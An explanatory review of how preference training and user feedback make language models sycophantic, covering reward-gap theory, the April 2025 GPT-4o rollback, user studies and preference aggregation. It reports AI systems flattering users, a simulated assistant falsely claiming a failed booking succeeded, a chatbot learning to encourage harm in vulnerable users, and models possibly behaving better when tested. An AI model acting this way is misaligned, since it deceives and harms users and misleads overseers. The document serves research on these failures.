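The evaluators prefer agreement 60% of the time in every cell. A policy can still reach 96% agreement because agreement scores slightly higher and strong optimisation amplifies that advantage. The policy's agreement rate therefore doesn't show how often people want agreement.

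In the bottom row, the reference model never agrees with the false belief. Training has no agreeing answers to reweight, so the rate stays at zero however biased the evaluators are. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident enough in its knowledge to ignore the user's stance is largely protected. The middle row suggests that the model would have to be very confident, since an agreement rate of only 1% before training becomes 37% at β = 0.1. Conversely, a reference model that always agrees has no correcting answers to reweight, so it will not learn to correct anyone from rewards alone.

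Evaluators can prefer agreeing answers in most comparisons even when the average log-odds favour corrections. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is crude flattery that wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of mixed pairs, but their average log-odds are −0.09 because the flattery loses so heavily. Very weak optimisation therefore reduces agreement very slightly. At β = 1, with the reference model again agreeing 30% of the time, agreement rises to 37%, since training has by then nearly eliminated the flattery and is promoting the plausible answers. Shapira and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which agreement rises under weak optimisation but falls under strong optimisation because a few corrections have very high scores. Exceptional scores can also be errors of the reward model, which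 is the more general problem of overoptimisation.

Real choices will not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap remains positive if the bias is large relative to the misfit. For instance, if the true and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.405 guarantees a positive gap if the predictions are wrong by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average. This condition is demanding, but the gap may well be positive even when it is not met.

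### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N produces a similar effect without any training. Write U(y) for the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than y. For y to win, it must fill one of the N places, and none of the other N − 1 answers may beat it, which has probability U(y)^(N−1). Selection therefore multiplies the probability of y by N·U(y)^(N−1), and, if there are no ties for first place,

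change in g = N·Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Best-of-N depends only on how the reward ranks answers, so the size of the gap between scores has no effect. In the example where 30% of sampled answers agree with the user, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so best-of-N returns an agreeing answer whenever it draws at least one. This happens with probability 1 − 0.7^N, which is 76% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 8. These figures would be the same if evaluators had favoured agreement in 51% of mixed pairs instead of 60%. In practice, the scores of agreeing answers and corrections overlap, so the probability rises more slowly with N, but having only a weak preference for agreement still limits sycophancy less under best-of-N than under a KL penalty.

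The answer selected also depends on which answers the model generates. Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic and had Claude 2's reward model choose among them. On the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always prefers the truth still picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the 4,096 answers was truthful in those cases.

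### Measuring the gap in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions from the dataset that Sharma and colleagues released. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user's position in half of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other half. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

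On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user only made a suggestion.

The researchers then tested whether this gap predicted behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, but best-of-N reduced it on the rest, which were the majority. These opposite effects of the same reward probably explain the mixed results of 2023.

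An average over all prompts can conceal this split. Suppose the reference model agrees 30% of the time on every prompt, and the reward gap is +0.405 on 35% of prompts and −0.405 on the other 65%. At β = 1, average agreement falls to 28%, so RLHF seems to reduce sycophancy slightly. At β = 0.1, the average is 34%, which still seems a modest change. But the model now agrees less than 1% of the time on the second group of prompts and 96% of the time on the first, so it will almost never correct a user who has a misconception from the first group.

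Shapira and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with a version that had undergone reinforcement learning, and found that the latter was more sycophantic. This result agrees with the theory but comes from a single pair of models.

The 30–40% figure needs some caution. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in warmth, length or assertiveness as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for these differences. Leng and colleagues found that reward models tend to score answers higher when they state confidence, and a similar bias towards style could account for part of the gap. Some prompts are also poor tests of truthfulness. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, where agreeing does no obvious harm. The reward models were also small by the standards of deployed systems, which may use larger ones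 trained on private data. The best-of-N result is more reliable than the percentage, because the sign of the gap predicted what happened to answers from a model that had received neither instruction.

### A penalty for agreement

If the gap causes the increase, lowering the reward for agreeing answers should prevent it. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest such correction. Among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the reference model does, they seek the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce.

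The KL divergence from the RLHF policy splits into two parts. One depends on the total probability of agreement, and the other on how probability is divided among the agreeing answers and among the correcting answers. The constraint limits only the total probability of agreement, so the closest policy reduces that total just enough to meet the limit and keeps RLHF's proportions within each kind of answer.

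Subtracting a constant λ from the reward of every agreeing answer does exactly this. It multiplies all their weights by exp(−λ/β) and leaves their proportions alone. Agreement returns to its original rate when m₁·exp(−λ/β) = m₀, which gives

λ = β·ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the worked example λ is 0.405 for every β, so the penalty cancels the evaluators' bias and agreement stays at 30%. It does not go lower. The penalty stops RLHF from adding sycophancy and leaves in place whatever the reference model had already.

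Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of compute and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ that keeps average agreement from rising. Because this λ limits only the average, agreement can still be high on some prompts. In the example with two groups of prompts at β = 0.1, a penalty of about 0.14 brings the average back to 30%, but the model still agrees with the user 85% of the time on the first group and almost never on the second.

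Either version requires the developer to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. Agreement can be implicit, for example when an answer selects only the facts that suit the user, and optimisation will favour agreeing answers that the detector misses. If the detector in the worked example misses one in five agreeing answers, then with λ = 0.405 and β = 1, agreement ends at 32%, close to the target. With β = 0.1 it reaches 84%, because the undetected answers keep their full reward advantage.

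Some evidence suggests that an imperfect detector can still help. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a linear probe to find markers of sycophancy in a reward model's activations. Penalising those markers made several open models less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues regard this as support for a single penalty, but they have not trained a model with their own correction. The main reason to prefer their minimal penalty is that it should preserve more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one, and whether it does is still unknown. Even if a policy is provably the closest to the RLHF policy, users may not notice the difference.

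### Whether preference data must cause sycophancy

Under the theory, sycophancy depends on a bias in mixed pairs. Cheng (2026) makes the much stronger claim, in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper with no new experiments, that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. The argument is that people's idea of a better answer depends on context and on many interacting qualities, and a choice between two answers compresses all of this into one bit. Agreement survives the compression because it correlates with perceived quality. Cheng recommends teaching models mainly what is wrong, since factual errors and contradictions are definite and checkable.

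Collecting more comparisons from the same evaluators, on the same kinds of prompts, measures their bias more precisely but does not remove it. If they favour agreement in 60% of pairs where one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, a perfect reward model will learn a reward gap of 0.405 in favour of agreement, and a million further comparisons will not shrink it. But preference data does not always favour agreement, because losing information in a comparison does not determine the direction of the remaining bias. If evaluators favour corrections, RLHF reduces sycophancy by the same formula, and Shapira and colleagues observed the corresponding reduction with best-of-N on most of their prompts.

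Cheng also cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude, which Anthropic trained partly with written principles and AI feedback, was less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. Their results do not support this. They found sycophancy in both Claude models they tested, including the 98% rate of false admissions, and GPT-4 was the best at resisting suggested answers.

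*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the data. It starts from the premise that agreement is often correct, so a preference for it proves little unless we know whether the user was right. The researchers used an AI grader to label users' claims and score how far each answer agreed with them. They then took how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers and subtracted how often they preferred the less agreeable one. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

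| Claims in the comparison | Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The Community Alignment dataset contains judgements from people in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values. Its margin in favour of agreeable answers is close to zero overall and slightly negative for invalid moral claims, which is evidence against the view that human comparisons inevitably favour flattery. In all three datasets, the most common result was that the preferred answer was neither more nor less agreeable than the alternative.

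Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. The Chatbot Arena column does not fit this description well, because its margin for invalid moral claims is larger than its margin for valid factual claims and exceeds the 20-point margin of a 60–40 split without ties. The worked example therefore plausibly resembles some real data, though the study did not train models on any of these datasets to see what they would learn.

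The reason the datasets differ is uncertain. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the misconception in the prompt. Chatbot Arena does ask users to judge answers to their own questions, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, evaluators and instructions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of people judging answers to their own prompts. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update made the influence of user feedback a practical concern in 2025.

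Replacing human evaluators with written rules does not automatically solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write grading instructions for attractive values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model twice under an AI judge, once with instructions that emphasised the value and once with instructions that suppressed it. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the value emphasised and 36.9% with it suppressed. The gap was modest, but it had grown throughout training and was positive for all 20 values, which the researchers had picked because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Values drawn at random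 produced effects in both directions.

Cheng's alternative is a rule against endorsing false claims, which is more direct than rewarding supportiveness. Like the agreement penalty, however, it requires someone or something to recognise false claims, and the crowd-workers in the 2023 study often could not do so when the misconceptions were hard.

### Sycophancy from other stages of training

Sycophancy would have other sources even if preferences were perfectly balanced. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* traces it back to pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. That 2026 paper cites work on the open model OLMo 2 in which a suggested answer began to sway the model within a few billion words or word fragments of training. This matters for the covariance result because pretraining helps set p, the rate of agreement that later training amplifies or reduces.

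Studies of OLMo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, disagree about how much sycophancy preference training adds. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how often models wrongly gave in to users on mathematical and medical questions. Supervised fine-tuning added 8.0 percentage points to that rate, DPO (the preference-training stage) added 2.2, and a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards added 11.7. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used a different measure of agreement and found that the rate more than doubled during DPO and that the increase persisted through the final stage. Both results may be correct, because sycophancy covers several behaviours and one training stage can affect them differently.

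The second paper also traced most of the increase to one part of the DPO data. That part was built with delta learning, a method in which the model learns from the contrast between a better and a worse answer, even if neither is especially good. Training on that part alone produced more sycophancy than training on the full dataset. Yet *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) searched the DPO data with AI judges and with probes of the model's activations and found very little sign of a preference for sycophantic answers.

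This finding limits one step in the theory of Shapira and colleagues, the link from comparisons to reward, which assumes that the reward reflects evaluators' choices on the prompt in question. A real model generalises from other prompts, and apparently it can learn to favour agreement from pairs in which agreement played no visible part. The covariance formula still applies to a DPO model, since the model's probabilities imply a reward for every answer. Checking a preference dataset for flattery is still worthwhile, but a developer who checked this one would have found almost nothing to remove.

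## What happens when users' own approval becomes the training signal

Most of the evaluators described so far judged answers because a researcher or developer asked them to. Developers can also collect ratings from an assistant's everyday users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath an answer. These clicks cost the developer nothing and show what customers like. Each click usually rates one answer, so the clicks do not provide the paired comparisons that a standard reward model needs, but other algorithms can learn from individual ratings.

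Users have a stake in the answers they rate, whereas hired raters mostly read strangers' questions and have none. A user who asks whether they were wrong to shout at their sister, for example, is judging an answer about themselves, and rates it before finding out whether the advice helped. The user's messages also give the model information about the person rating its answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually has no such information about a hired annotator, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average. When users give the ratings, it can learn what pleases each kind of person. Some users will be lonely, ill or easily led, and may approve of an answer that most others would reject.

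### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

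OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail about the training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the feature that carries information about a user between conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

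Changes that are harmless alone can do damage together, because the effect of each signal depends on its weight as well as its content. Suppose the main signal scores an answer that agrees with the user 0.5 lower than one that corrects them, and the thumbs signal scores it 1 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the agreeing answer scores 0.2 lower overall, and training makes it rarer. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.1 higher, and training makes it more common. This happens through the same covariance mechanism that amplifies any small advantage in reward.

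OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users. None of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong decision.

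The A/B test was a weak check on this change. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the model. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them. Casper and colleagues had identified this overlap between training and testing.

OpenAI established that the update had made the model more sycophantic and that its own review had not caught this. It was less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have contributed. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which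 would have been the most direct test. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a very sycophantic model can pass a large developer's review, but weaker evidence that users' clicks made it sycophantic.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, including deception and personality problems, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch review, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In its earlier account, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. It did not promise to stop training on users' approval. Both accounts appeared within days of the rollback, too early to report whether the new measures worked.

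### What agreement does to the people who receive it

An A/B test can show that users like an agreeable model, but it does not measure how the agreement affects them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026). They focused on what they call social sycophancy, where a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, even when no factual claim is at stake. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the reply contradicts the user but still flatters them.

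The researchers tested 11 models, four proprietary and seven with publicly available weights, and found that on average they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The tests ran between March and August 2025 and included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. The GPT-4o version dated from November 2024, so its results do not reflect the update that OpenAI withdrew.

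That average covers three quite different sets of prompts. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, since the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. On 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

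Both rates exclude answers in which the model took no explicit side. A typical model explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action in only about 885 of its answers to the 3,027 requests for advice, so the rates reflect the models' explicit verdicts more than their advice as a whole. But Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the remaining answers in other ways.

The third set came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The Decoder describes one case from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular Reddit reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the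 writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The 51% figure shows clearly that the models often failed to tell users they were at fault, but it is a poor measure of how strongly they lean towards the user. According to the preprint, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would also have sided with the writer about half the time. The human rate for these posts is zero because the researchers selected them that way, although they found similar results with judgements from online crowd-workers. Presenting the same conflict from each side measures that leaning better. *When the market asks no price* reports that on ELEPHANT, a benchmark that includes such a test, models affirmed both sides of moral conflicts in 48% of cases, so their verdicts in those cases seem to have depended on who was asking.

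Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted about it, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. One also varied the warmth of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed an AI or a person had written it. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds of live chat with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed either to approve or to disapprove of the user's behaviour.

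The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the critical ones, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, varying warmth | Imagined quarrel, varying stated source | Live chat about a real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
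| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to ask the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants' willingness to repair the relationship by apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour fell by about 10% in the live chats and by 21% to 28% in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. A warmer tone made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. People rated a reply lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much, so labelling advice as AI-generated would probably not protect them.

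These experiments compare approval with disapproval and include no neutral adviser, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, the critical version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" whatever the user had done. Some participants may have preferred the sycophantic version because the critical version was unfair to them. The most important comparison for a developer, between a sycophantic model and a tactful one that criticises only real faults, is still an open question.

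Cheng and colleagues also did not isolate RLHF as the cause of sycophancy. They measured finished models without comparing them with the same models before preference training, and in the live chats they instructed the model to be sycophantic. The experiments do show what users' ratings would reward. If people give higher marks to advice that leaves them less willing to apologise, a developer who trains on those marks will get more of that advice.

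Thumbs-up data from real use fit this concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. Among conversations that users had submitted as feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind had more thumbs-ups than the baseline. The researchers also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it did not reliably favour the safer ones. The link in the feedback data is only a correlation, and someone attached to an assistant may rate it generously whatever it writes.

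### When only a few users reward harmful answers

The most serious cases are rare. In 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076%, for example where the model had confirmed a user's delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. If the model can tell these users apart from everyone else, their approval can still influence training, even though other users' ratings far outnumber theirs.

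Suppose that 2% of users approve when a model encourages them to do something self-destructive, and the other 98% disapprove. Encouragement scores 1 with the first group and −1 with the second, while sensible advice scores 0 with everyone. If nothing in the conversation distinguishes the groups, encouragement scores −0.96 on average, and training with β = 0.1 almost eliminates it. If users' messages reveal which group they belong to, the ideal policy treats the groups differently, because it reweights the answers to each prompt separately. If the reference model encourages everyone 1% of the time, the trained model encourages the susceptible users more than 99% of the time and the others almost never. The rate across all users rises only from 1% to 2%, which a tester could easily overlook.

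Williams and colleagues produced this kind of targeting in a simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. They then trained the model over several rounds with KTO, an algorithm designed for ratings of single answers. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Most had backgrounds that implied they were independent, while the rest had backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The second group gave high ratings to answers that encouraged the harmful behavior.

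Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. When the researchers wrote two descriptions of a user that differed only in character traits, the trained model responded well to one and harmfully to the other. The targeting also appeared when the descriptions did not say that the susceptible users were gullible.

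Users' ratings can mislead even when the users aren't vulnerable. In another setting, the model was supposed to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error, and the users could not see the tool. They gave low ratings to answers that mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Lang and colleagues predict this kind of hidden failure when an evaluator sees only part of the work.

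Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training, using two public datasets of human preferences. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the mix, probably because a model learns little from general examples of safe conversation about how to respond to the particular users who reward harmful behaviour.

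The other remedy was to filter the training data. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations in which it judged the assistant's behaviour harmful, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a list of written principles and one that graded harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from learning to lie about the ticket, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

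Standard tests mostly failed to detect this behaviour. Training often left the models' scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, even when every simulated user rewarded harm. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded it, the scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harm in place, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the remedy was working. An AI judge could recognise the more blatant behaviour when it read conversations like those used in training, but normally only the developer has these. The model's written reasoning was also unreliable, because it usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

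The ratings came from simulated users, not real people, and the researchers designed those users to reward harmful answers. They describe one of their other settings, in which users had good experiences after taking harmful advice, as unrealistic. The results are therefore better evidence about what training can do with such ratings than about how many people would give them. The results don't seem to depend on one small model, since several Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same kind of training. The finding about the 2% makes it less important whether the average simulated user is realistic, because a model can learn harmful behavior from a small group of users whose ratings reward it and whose messages distinguish them from other users.

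### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these for sycophancy, which included giving in under pressure and praising ideas more than they deserved. It rated 9% of the conversations sycophantic overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was twice as high when users had pushed back against an answer.

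Anthropic's 9% covers every kind of request for guidance, including many where the user had done nothing wrong, while the 51% covers only Reddit disputes in which the community had blamed the writer. The difference between the two figures therefore does not show that sycophancy has fallen.

Anthropic reports that sycophancy fell between successive models. It studied how users push back in conversations about relationships and generated artificial conversations with the same patterns. During training, the model wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles, so the reward did not depend on whether a user would have liked the answer. Anthropic then had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus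 4.6. Sycophancy also fell in Claude Mythos Preview, and both models improved on other kinds of personal guidance.

The test is deliberately hard, because a model tends to stay consistent with what has already been said in a conversation. Its rates therefore do not describe ordinary use. Much else changed between the models, and Anthropic does not say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. The graders were also Claude models, although staff checked a small sample of their verdicts by hand.

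In June 2026 Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. Answers that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising had become slightly more common, which suggests that some of the correction may have gone too far. Sonnet 5's responses also mentioned the possibility of being tested more often than those of earlier models. Anthropic found that this had only modest effects on the model's behaviour, but a model that can detect a test could be less sycophantic during tests than with real users.

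All these declines are in Claude models, and Anthropic measured them itself. Cheng and colleagues finished their tests in August 2025, before these models appeared. But they have released their datasets, so other researchers could run the same prompts on current models from any company.

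## How one reward score can override minority preferences

A model can learn to answer users differently when their messages show what kind of people they are. Often the messages don't show this, and the reward model has to give each answer a single score for everyone. If people disagree about which answer is better, the model is trained to favor the one with the higher score, usually without anyone having decided how to resolve the disagreement.

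Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Answer A is worth 1 unit of benefit to 60% of people and 0 to the other 40%, while B is worth 10 units to that 40% and 0 to everyone else. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.405, as in the sycophancy example. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, training with β = 0.1 makes the model give A about 98% of the time, even though A's average benefit is 0.6 and B's is 4.

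As in Casper and colleagues' example of a single evaluator, the comparisons didn't record how strong the preferences were, so a mild majority preference outweighed a strong minority one. Training then turned a 60–40 split into a nearly uniform answer. These are separate problems, and either can occur alone. If every preference were worth 1 unit, A would be better on average, but the 40% would still almost never get the answer they prefer. If the model gave A exactly 60% of the time, its answers would reflect the split in opinion, but the average benefit would be 1.96, less than half of what B alone would provide.

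### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects evaluators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the evaluator's identity. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This saves most users a little reading, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

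A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons from people with different preferences provably ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is essentially its average chance of beating the other answers when evaluators compare all pairs equally often. With two answers this is a majority vote, but a third answer can change the result. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. B then scores highest, with an average of 70% to A's 60%, even though most people prefer A to B.

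| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but if every pair is compared equally often, B gets the higher reward because its average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these win rates puts B's reward about 0.31 above A's. If the starting model is equally likely to give each answer, and the KL penalty weight β is 0.1, the trained model gives B about 95% of the time. With only A and B to choose from, it would give A 98% of the time. Including C happens to help the minority here. If the majority had ranked C between A and B, and the minority had ranked it last, A's average win rate would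 have been 80% and B's 40%.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to vote tactically. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that evaluators whose comparisons train a reward model have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

A better method of fitting the reward score cannot recover the strength of people's preferences from their choices alone. Suppose the numbers in the first example were reversed, so that A was worth 10 to the majority and B was worth 1 to the minority. Everyone would make the same choices as before, but A would now be the better answer on average. A method that uses only the choices must treat the two cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds even with unlimited comparisons.

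They also found that the problem disappears if people's differences from the average are random and follow the same, reasonably behaved distribution for every answer. The learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. The problem arises with answers like the grant information, which matter enormously to some people and hardly at all to others. Even then, they note, ignoring how strongly people feel may have an advantage, because catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

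One proposed method trains the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that evaluators disagree. Researchers tested the method on Anthropic's public preference data, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two without marking which was which. The method can therefore detect a disagreement that nobody recorded, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it.

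### Preference collapse

Even a reward model that captures the split in opinion perfectly can produce a policy that distorts it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the ideal policy reproduces evaluators' preferences if β = 1 and the reference model gives all the answers equally often, which no real language model does. If 40% of people prefer answer B to answer A, but the reference model gives B only 1% of the time, a model trained with β = 1 will give B 0.7% of the time. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the minority's answer disappears.

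They therefore replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that training maximises the average of

r(x,y) − log π(y|x).

The same rearrangement that gave the ideal RLHF policy now gives

π(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / (the sum of exp(r(x,y′)) over all answers y′).

Under this policy, the odds of A against B are exp(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), the same as the odds that an evaluator prefers A to B. If evaluators split 60–40 between A and B, the model's answers do too, regardless of the reference model's probabilities for the two.

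Removing the reference model causes a problem because that model also keeps the text fluent. Almost all possible strings of words are nonsense, and the reward model has not learned to score them. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, OPT-1.3B, this way, it produced unreadable text. Its perplexity, which is low when text is predictable, exceeded 2,300, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Their practical version applies the new term only to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model and keeps a KL-style penalty on the rest. It brought the policy 29% closer to the reward model's preferences on Llama-2-7B and 41% closer on OPT-1.3B.

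These experiments compare the probabilities of particular texts, but a longer text is usually less probable regardless of its content, and the same view can be worded in many ways. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of which opinions a model expresses. They also measure agreement with a reward model, not with people.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proposes a less drastic change, which is to weight the two parts of the KL penalty separately. One part rewards variety, and the other penalizes answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. In the first worked example, with a weight of 1 on variety and 0.1 on staying near the reference model, the model would produce A 60% of the time instead of 98%.

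But matching the split among evaluators is the wrong aim when some of them are mistaken. If 40% choose a false answer to a factual question, a model that matches the split will give that answer 40% of the time. The comparisons look the same whether evaluators have different values or some of them have made an error.

### How much average benefit training can lose

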